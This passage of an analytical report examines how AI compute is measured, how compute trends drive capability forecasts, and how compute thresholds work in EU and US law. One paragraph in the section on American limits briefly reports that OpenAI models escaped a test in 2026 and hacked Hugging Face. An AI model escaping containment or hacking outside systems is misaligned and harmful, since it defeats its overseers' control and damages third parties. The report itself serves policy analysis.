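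The choice of which older method to use as the baseline can matter far more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, all trained with the same methods, and assumes that this design needs half the compute of an ordinary Transformer at every scale. Efficiency then grows by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

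Using an LSTM as the fixed baseline therefore inflates growth in adjusted compute, as fixed prices once inflated US output growth. One remedy, as with output, is to compare each year's methods with those of the year before and chain the results. Mixture of experts would then add a factor of two in the year developers adopted it and nothing afterwards. However, the chained figure would no longer show how much compute an LSTM would need to match a current model.

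Davidson uses the distinction to examine whether AI systems that do AI research could improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. Many models of such an "intelligence explosion" depend on the ratio between growth in algorithmic efficiency and growth in research effort. Analysts who measure efficiency while training runs are growing overestimate how fast it would improve on a fixed amount of hardware. Davidson expects the error to be small because he thinks companies compare their methods every few months, too short a time for compute to grow much. He is guessing about this practice and asks companies to publish the data.

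Forecasts of a self-sustaining acceleration depend heavily on the rate of efficiency progress. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds such an acceleration in 49 percent of its simulations. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than uncertainty about any other single estimate in the model.

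### Inference as a substitute for training

Effective compute excludes the operations a model uses after training, although these can partly replace training. Game-playing programs showed this trade-off early. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined more than 100 million positions per second, guided by handwritten rules. AlphaGo, which DeepMind trained to recognise promising moves, examined far fewer positions and still beat the best human players at Go, a more complex game.

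The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising current models' budgets from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved their performance on software tasks by about 25 percent. About 8 percent of the tasks in the institute's narrow cybersecurity suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens.

AISI also estimated time horizons, defined here as how long a human takes to do tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. On cybersecurity tasks, the leading models had a horizon of about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the fitted trend for models released over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper with the larger budget.

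A rough calculation shows how much training compute the larger budget might replace. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that time horizons on software tasks rise in proportion to e^(3.69 × C). With their average k of 0.168, the horizon is proportional to training compute to the power 0.62, so a sevenfold longer horizon would require about 23 times as much training compute. AISI's models achieved the sevenfold increase with 20 times as many tokens. Using the k values of the three Llama families instead gives estimates from 14 to about 80 times as much training compute. The two studies also used different tasks, so the estimate is only accurate to an order of magnitude.

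For a single task, extra inference takes much less compute than extra training. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token needs about 10^19 FLOP to process 50 million tokens. Increasing a training run 23-fold from 10^25 FLOP would take an additional 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Even if the larger model took no more compute to run, the bigger training run would save compute overall only after about 23 million such tasks. A company with many customers may therefore prefer to put more compute into training, while someone with one very important task can let an existing model work for longer.

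A simple way to put both inputs into one number is to add weighted logarithms:

*combined score = ln(effective training compute) + w × ln(inference compute per task)*

The weight w measures how much training a given increase in inference can replace. If 20 times the tokens can replace 23 times the training compute, w is ln 23 / ln 20, or about 1.05. Analysts can fit the formula with an ordinary regression, but no single weight works for every task and model. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model in AISI's tests stopped improving within its usual budget, so w would fall to zero there. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

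The formula also treats the two inputs as independent. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), the best way to use inference compute depends on both task difficulty and the ability the model acquired in training. AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large budgets fits that theory. An analyst would need to add at least one term for the interaction, and developers rarely publish enough data to estimate it.

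### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, once required new safety tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute. How soon a company reaches such a trigger depends on the efficiency estimate. If training compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute rises fourfold in about seven months with a threefold annual efficiency gain, and in three months with a 60-fold gain.

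When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said the model had not reached the fourfold threshold relative to Claude 3 Opus. Yet the new model scored nearly twice as high on an internal test of agentic coding. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's statement because the company had not published the models' training compute. Commentators also found no detailed description of the calculation, only references suggesting that it relied on pretraining loss.

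They disagreed about what the term meant for small models that developers train on unusually large amounts of text to make them cheap to run. In one commentator's example, a company trains three models in succession, where N is the number of parameters in the first:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N | 20N | 120N² |
| Second | N/3 | 180N | 360N² |
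| Third | 3N | 60N | 1,080N² |

The second model performs about as well as the first, despite using three times the compute. If the company multiplies each model's actual compute by a fixed factor for its methods, effective compute rises threefold at each step and the rule never triggers new tests. If it instead defines effective compute as the compute an efficiently balanced model would need for the same performance, the figure stays flat from the first model to the second, then rises ninefold with the third, which triggers new tests.

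The capability scores from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provide an indirect check on Anthropic's statement. Claude 3 Opus scores 1.67 and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81. That difference corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase in effective compute with the average k, and only 3.2-fold with the lowest k, so the statement is plausible. The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scores 1.97. With the average k, its effective compute is about 2.6-fold above the June version and 6-fold above Opus, so whether it reaches the threshold depends on which earlier model Anthropic compares it with.

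## How the choice of measure changes a forecast

Every compute-based forecast combines an estimate of the compute a future ability will need with a trend for how fast compute is growing. Three well-known forecasts use different measures for both parts, and how well they match later data has varied widely.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) starts from the training compute such a system might need with the methods of 2020. Her lowest comparison was the roughly 10^24 operations that a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Her highest was the roughly 10^41 operations of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She then projected what developers could afford:

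*affordable effective compute = operations per dollar × spending on the largest run × algorithmic efficiency*

Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years and algorithmic efficiency every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Together, these trends increase the largest run's effective compute about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. Her median date for transformative AI was around 2050.

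Operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency have since grown faster than Cotra assumed. Epoch AI now estimates that performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, and the 2024 study of language-model loss put the doubling time for algorithmic efficiency at about eight months. But her spending figure looks too high. At October 2025 rental prices for H100s, $1 billion would have bought about 8 × 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok 4, the largest run in a data table that Epoch AI published with its analysis of AI progress, took an estimated 5 × 10^26.

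The errors don't cancel out. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that rate continues and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, effective compute will increase a thousandfold in 2.7 years. At Cotra's rates, the same increase would take 7.7 years.

In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think a somewhat less capable system would be enough. The compute requirement is still the weakest part of the forecast. At her growth rates, each tenfold increase in the requirement delays the forecast date by 2.6 years, so her lowest and highest comparisons give dates more than 40 years apart.

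### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (2025) is a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. For its compute forecast, Romeo Dean measured installed capacity in H100-equivalents. He expected the world total to rise from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year, with chips improving 1.35-fold a year and chip production growing 1.65-fold. He also expected a leading company's share to rise from 5–10 percent to 15–20 percent.

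The forecast of installed capacity has held up well so far. Dean's growth rate implies about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million. The total then grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, faster than he expected. At that rate, it will reach about 101 million at the end of 2027.

But the scenario's dates depend only partly on hardware. *AI 2027* takes the date at which AI systems become better than the best human programmers from a separate forecast, which extrapolates the length of tasks AI can do. Dean's hardware figures help determine how many of those systems a company can run at once. H100-equivalents may understate growth in that number, since Li found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year.

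### Task length and research compute

The evaluation organisation METR also measures time horizons, but at a 50 percent success rate instead of AISI's 80 percent. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* ties this trend to a developer's research compute, which includes experiments and training runs but not the compute used to serve customers.

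The model has two steps. In the first, the time horizon is proportional to effective training compute raised to a power γ. In the second, experiments produce better algorithms, so algorithmic efficiency grows at r times the rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, then

*growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of research compute*

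where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. The researchers estimate γ at 0.454, and an estimate for OpenAI puts r at about 0.95. The product is about 0.89, so doubling research compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.85. If research compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon.

For the forecast, the researchers took the ratio between the two growth rates directly from OpenAI's history. They reconstructed its research spending from tax filings and Epoch AI's data and converted it into operations. They then used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which imply that growth slows from about 2028. They also assumed that operations per dollar keep improving at their 2018–2025 rate, so the forecast depends on price-performance as well as spending.

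With this slowdown, a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of half the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they still require falls in the slow period.

The evidence for a constant γ comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within them, or 95 percent after correcting for models trained on more text than is efficient. But the lines flattened slightly at the top, and allowing for declining returns increased the delay in reaching a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

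The model also rules out a self-sustaining software acceleration, because it assumes that compute rather than research labour limits progress. Adding human researchers to the model reduces the effect of halving compute growth only slightly, from a 50 percent cut in the growth of the time horizon to a 45 percent cut. Adding AI researchers could change the result much more.

Later data weakens the assumption of steady growth. Epoch AI found that METR's time-horizon trend sped up by about 40 percent in October 2024. Time horizons may also become less useful as a forecasting target. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

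### How long a thousandfold rise takes

Suppose a forecaster expects some milestone when "compute" has risen a thousandfold. With a growth factor of g per year, this takes

*years = ln 1000 / ln g*

The table applies the formula to five published rates, starting in December 2026. The first four rates come from Epoch AI, and the last comes from Korinek and McKelvey's index of AI output.

| Measure | Period of the rate | Growth per year | Years to 1,000-fold | Date |
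|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar | 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 17.3 | 2044 |
| Capacity additions | since 2024 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2034 |
| Computing capacity | since 2022 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 2032 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 2031 |
| Quality-adjusted AI output | 2024 | 23.9 | 2.2 | 2029 |

The dates span 15 years, although all five rates are for the same industry in overlapping periods. The rates of 2.5 and 3.3 are for the same quantity over different years, and including the 2023 surge makes the date almost two years earlier.

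Errors in the growth rate change the forecast wait much more when the trend is slow. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth in performance per dollar, 1.36 to 1.66 times a year, gives a wait of 14 to 22 years. For computing capacity, the interval of 2.7 to 4.1 times a year gives five to seven years. Korinek and McKelvey's figure is far less certain than either, but replacing it with the sixfold annual growth implied by Zhu's price index only lengthens the wait from 2.2 to 3.9 years.

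Two of the rates cover a single year, so extending them for several more years assumes that the year measured was typical. Li's figure reflects a particular change of chip generation.

### Why the dates diverge

A change of unit cannot by itself change a forecast. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest training run. Each year, budgets double, performance per dollar rises 1.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency triples. The forecaster can state the requirement in any of three units:

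| Unit | Shortfall today | Requirement falls per year | Supply grows per year | Years until they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | 1,000-fold | – | 9-fold | 3.1 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1,000-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold | 3.1 |
| Dollars | 1,000-fold | 4.5-fold | 2-fold | 3.1 |

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, and cheaper chips further reduce the dollars needed. The shortfall therefore shrinks by a factor of nine each year in every unit, so the forecast date is the same whichever unit is used.

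The dates diverge when a forecaster fixes the requirement in one unit and takes the growth rate from another. For example, if the forecaster holds the requirement at 1,000 times today's FLOP even though algorithms are improving, the wait doubles to 6.3 years. If the forecaster also ignores growing budgets and uses performance per dollar alone, the wait becomes 17 years. Counting better algorithms twice, once in a falling FLOP requirement and again in the growth of effective compute, makes the forecast too early, with a wait of 2.1 years.

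Even a consistent forecast depends on which components keep growing. Performance per dollar is the right trend for a fixed budget and fixed methods. Capacity additions also reflect rising spending, which makes the 7.5-year figure doubtful. If performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, it rises only 20-fold in that time, so spending would have to rise 50-fold. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, or about $240 billion a year at that rate. Fifty times that is about $12 trillion a year, roughly two fifths of current US output.

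If capacity additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will rise a thousandfold in 7.5 years, but spending growth will probably slow well before then. If they grow at that rate for three more years and then only as fast as performance per dollar, the same rise takes 13.4 years. A forecaster who relies on capacity additions should therefore state how long spending can keep rising. The forecast of time horizons uses OpenAI's projections for this, and Cotra capped spending at 1 percent of a large economy's output.

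### Training compute or release date

If compute is a good basis for forecasts, it should predict capability better than release date does. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested this with 38 language models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each forecasting method to the earliest group, and used it to predict the second. They then fitted each method to the first two groups to predict the third, and to the first three to predict the fourth.

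Their measure of compute was the fewest operations that would have produced the same loss with an efficient balance of model size and training text. It left out reinforcement learning and inference. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly. Others first predicted a general measure of capability, either ratings from users who compare two models' answers or a single score summarising several benchmarks.

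The table shows the typical error for models at the frontier, in percentage points.

| Method | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through user ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through a combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better than compute in both two-step methods, and compute did slightly better in the direct one. Each group had few frontier models, so differences of a point or two mean little. In a separate test on all the models, predictions from compute had an error of 10.2 points, compared with 14.6 for predictions from release date. Compute is the better guide to a model picked at random because small and large models appear in the same month.

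Release date predicts the capabilities of frontier models well because it stands in for everything that improves with time, including compute, algorithms and data. But because it combines these factors, a forecast based on dates cannot account for a chip shortage or a legal limit on training until the trend has already changed.

Pimpale and colleagues had little choice but to make their own forecast without training compute, because developers no longer publish it for most leading models. Using release dates and user ratings, they predicted that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Anthropic reported about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The forecast was somewhat too high, although the researchers had warned it might be too low because it ignored extra inference compute.

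Epoch AI's table of time horizons shows how loosely compute and capability can be related when methods differ.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 27 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 110 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 42 |
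| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 137 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 54 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute but has a time horizon eight times as long. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were released a month apart, and Grok 4 used 7.6 times as much compute. With a scaling exponent γ of 0.454, Grok 4's time horizon should be 2.5 times as long as GPT-5's, but its measured horizon is shorter. Their uncertainty ranges overlap widely and both compute figures are estimates, so this pair alone doesn't refute the relationship, but it does show that a forecaster cannot infer one model's ability from its compute.

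### The acceleration of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a harder test, because its growth sped up while growth in computing capacity slowed. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit has a break on April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of about 85 percent.

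| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the break | 8.3 | 6–11 |
| Points per year after the break | 15.5 | 13–18 |
| Ratio | 1.85 | 1.3–3.1 |
| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 – August 2024 |

When Epoch AI resampled the data, two lines fit better than one in 80 to 90 percent of cases, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra line. Epoch AI did not compare the two-line fit with a smooth curve, so the speed-up may have been gradual rather than sudden.

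Meanwhile, growth in capacity additions fell by about half on a logarithmic scale after the surge of 2023. A forecaster who expected capability to follow capacity additions would have predicted a slowdown.

Training compute doesn't explain the acceleration either. Doubling it adds about 2.8 points, according to the average estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, converted to the index's current scale. To add the extra seven points a year, annual growth in training compute would have had to rise from fivefold to about 30-fold, and no published estimate shows an increase close to that.

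Epoch AI's preferred explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Companies adopted this training at different times, so researchers can look for a jump at each one.

| Developer | Earlier model | Reasoning model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (August 2024), 129.1 | o1-preview (September 2024), 135.8 | 6.7 |
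| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024), 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025), 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 141.8 | 7.5 |

DeepSeek's pair is the most informative because the company built R1 on V3. By Epoch AI's estimates, R1 took only 18 percent more training compute in total than V3. At the average rate, that increase would add less than one point, and a gain of 6.6 points would have required about five times the compute. Google's gain is much smaller, though the score for Gemini 2.0 Flash is very uncertain.

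The timing fits less well, because OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, after the end of the 90 percent interval for the break. The method may be responsible. It forces the two lines to meet, so a sudden jump in September would pull the meeting point to an earlier date. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and on the day of the release the reasoning line is already almost five points above the other.

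A one-time jump would not explain why progress stayed fast. In the later analysis, reasoning models improved by 14 points a year up to mid-2026, compared with 6 points for non-reasoning models. All four developers in the table had reasoning models by February 2025, so late adopters catching up cannot explain the fast progress over the following year and a half.

Developers may have kept up the pace by rapidly expanding reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's notes, reinforcement learning used about 10 percent as much compute as pretraining for OpenAI's o3 and up to 100 percent as much for Grok 4. While this stage is small, a developer can multiply it tenfold with little effect on total training compute. Once it is as large as pretraining, it can grow only about as fast as the total. If this explanation is right, progress should eventually slow, but no slowdown had appeared by November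 2026. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, compared with a trend estimate of about 168 for that month (90 percent interval roughly 164 to 174).

Another possibility is that the 2023 surge in chip sales affected the models a year or so later, once companies had installed the chips and trained on them. That delay would fit a break in 2024. But the slower growth in sales since then should have affected the models by 2026, and their scores kept rising as quickly as before.

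Part of the acceleration could also come from the tests. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards cover mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning training improves. If these newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, steady progress can look like an acceleration. The index is supposed to correct for this, but it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. METR's tasks have a similar weakness, since METR combined several sets of very different lengths. The speed-up in time horizons is therefore not fully independent confirmation of the acceleration.

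The pairs in the table suggest that reasoning training is the main cause, since a delay in using new chips cannot explain a jump within a month. They cannot show how much of the jump would remain with different benchmarks.

### Errors in training compute estimates

All tests of training compute rely on figures that developers mostly keep secret. Epoch AI says its compute data is much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. It estimates that GPT-5 took about 6 × 10^25 operations to train, but the figure could be anywhere from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet started from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that training cost "a few $10M's" and used an assumed price for the chips.

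For some models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, Epoch AI's notes give a compute figure inferred from benchmark scores. These figures are useful for judging whether a model might exceed a legal threshold. But using them to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular and would make the relationship look stronger than it is.

In Anthropic's recent disclosure, Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on the disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, making the same point. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the company's limit of 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models includes reinforcement learning.

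Extending the published trend of fivefold annual growth from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations in March 2023 gives about 6 × 10^27 in September 2026, some 60 times Anthropic's figure. The comparison is imperfect because the trend follows the largest runs, while Anthropic's statement covers most, but not all, of its models. The strongest models may well have used more, as someone noted in a reply to backslashN.

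The effect of such errors on a forecast depends on their pattern. If every estimate is three times the true value, the growth rate is still correct. Only the date when training runs reach a given size is wrong, by about eight months if runs grow fivefold a year.

An error that increases over time is more serious. Suppose the compute estimates were accurate in 2020 and three times too high by 2026. Compute would then have grown about 4.2-fold a year instead of fivefold. Analysts usually calculate algorithmic efficiency from the progress that compute doesn't explain, so they would have underestimated its growth by the same factor of 1.2 a year. The two errors cancel in a forecast that extends both trends, but a forecast of what happens if compute stops growing would overstate the slowdown. Kaplan's view that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains supports the possibility that its growth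 has been underestimated.

Random errors in the compute figures push the efficiency estimate the other way. They make a regression underestimate the effect of compute, so it attributes some of the progress that compute produced to algorithms. If the errors vary as much as true compute does across models, the estimated effect of compute is half the real one.

These problems affect research spending less, because analysts can work from company accounts and financial reporting instead of guessing the size of each training run. They still have to estimate how much of a company's spending went to research rather than to serving customers, and what the company paid for its chips.

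## Training-compute thresholds in law

A law with a compute threshold has to classify every model as above or below it, whereas a forecaster can work with a compute estimate that is off by a factor of three. European lawmakers set their threshold at 10^25 operations of training compute, and American lawmakers have mostly chosen 10^26.

| Rule | Training compute | Other tests | Position in December 2026 |
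|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission can also designate a model | Applies since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue for the strictest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Takes effect in January 2027 |

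### The European presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", mainly those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Since nobody can test a model before it exists, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such abilities.

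The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, did not change that number. It still appears on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026. The article also requires the Commission to change the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the rule, although only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. A provider should estimate a model's training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and give the figure to two significant digits. Otherwise, the provider must keep counting compute, because the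 guidelines treat everything it later does to the model as part of the model's development. Reinforcement learning can therefore push a model over the limit months after pretraining.

A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. It can't argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission also says that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of ability, so the legal category changes as the leading models improve, even though the compute threshold that triggers the presumption stays the same.

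A second, lower limit helps determine whether the Act treats a model as general-purpose. The guidelines set it at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is only indicative. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even though it exceeds the limit.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies a model someone else trained takes on a provider's duties for the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's compute, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

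The Commission expects few modifications at present to reach a third of the original model's training compute. Some important modifications would fall below that limit. For example, the reasoning training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 made the model much more capable but took only about 18 percent more compute. If another company had done the same training on V3, it would have stayed well below the limit.

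### The American limits

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and the safety tests they ran on those models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. After President Trump revoked the order, state lawmakers wrote the 10^26 threshold into law.

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that the developer makes after the original training run. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model above the threshold, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also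 publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. California's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a different second test, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul replaced it with California's revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

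The limits came under pressure in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the hack reportable under SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

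Anthropic had already proposed a lower threshold in June. The Chinese outlet 新浪科技's *Anthropic 万字长文* (2026) lists the proposal's criteria as training compute above 10^25 FLOP, more than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. Under the proposal, governments could block the release of models that pose catastrophic risks.

### A fixed number drifts in two directions

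EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act's limit in December 2023, three years ago. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability after T years is

*compute needed = 10^25 / g^T*

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 FLOP at the start takes about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP after three years. If it falls sixfold each year, the same ability takes about 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than half of the Commission's threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose.

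The cost of reaching a given capability falls just as quickly. In a Q&A on the Act, the European Commission estimated that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros. At March 2026 rental prices for H100s, 10^25 operations cost about $16.5 million. Reaching the same capability three years later would cost about $610,000 at the threefold rate and $76,000 at the sixfold rate, even if rental prices stayed the same. These figures assume that the efficiency gains also apply to small training runs, which is doubtful for methods that save more compute at larger scale.

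So a fixed limit lets ever stronger models pass underneath. At the same time it covers ever more models, because training runs keep growing.

Income tax has the second of these problems. Suppose a tax bracket starts at $50,000 and both prices and wages rise by 4 percent a year. Someone who earns $45,000 enters the bracket within three years without getting any richer. The United States has therefore adjusted its federal income tax brackets for inflation since 1985. An AI developer that only keeps pace with the industry crosses a fixed compute threshold in the same way.

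The comparison with tax is limited because a dollar buys less each year, while a training operation produces more capability. A tax authority can correct for inflation by raising its brackets. An AI regulator has to decide what to hold constant, and that choice determines whether the threshold should rise or fall. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP and assumes that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year.

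| Years | Same ability, 3-fold efficiency gains | Same ability, 6-fold efficiency gains | Same distance from the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^27 |

After three years, the compute threshold needed to keep covering the same level of capability is more than 3,000 times lower than the one needed to keep covering only the largest training runs. The threshold should fall over time if a given level of capability is dangerous no matter who has it. It should rise if the aim is to monitor the most advanced models, perhaps because society has had time to adapt to older ones. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits the second case better.

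### How many models the limits cover

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each limit. They project the total compute available for AI, assign 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release, and divide that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They assume total compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of the 3.4-fold growth implied by the compute forecast behind *AI 2027* and the 6.3-fold growth in historical training data. They give the lower estimate three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective.

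The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| Limit | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |

The median projection for new models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP rises from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028, so a regulator would need more staff every year to keep up. Epoch AI similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators will have to either oversee a large number of models or raise the threshold.

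Actual counts have fitted the forecast for 10^25 so far. Epoch AI had recorded 24 models above that threshold by the end of 2024 and about 30 by mid-April 2025, when only two models had passed 10^26. At that pace, the count above 10^25 would reach about 45 by the end of 2025. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count within the forecast interval, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the support.

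The number of models above a limit also differs from the number a law covers. Some models are released only in China, and others generate only images. On the other hand, companies that modify a model can acquire duties of their own. The database behind the forecast includes only notable models, such as those that are widely cited or expensive to train, so the true totals are probably higher.

Kumar and Manning then tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, covering each new model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. The median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend.

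This stability follows almost directly from their assumptions. In their data, the share of all training compute that goes to models up to a given size is roughly proportional to that size. If the largest run uses a share s of the year's training compute, the number of models within a factor of ten of it is then about

*number of models = ln 10 / s*

Growth in total compute cancels out. Kumar and Manning assume that s lies mostly between 5 and 50 percent, with a median of about 16 percent. The median gives 14.6 models, while 5 percent gives 46 and 50 percent gives about 5. The count therefore stays steady only if the industry's concentration doesn't change much. The actual counts from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

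### Compute that the rules miss

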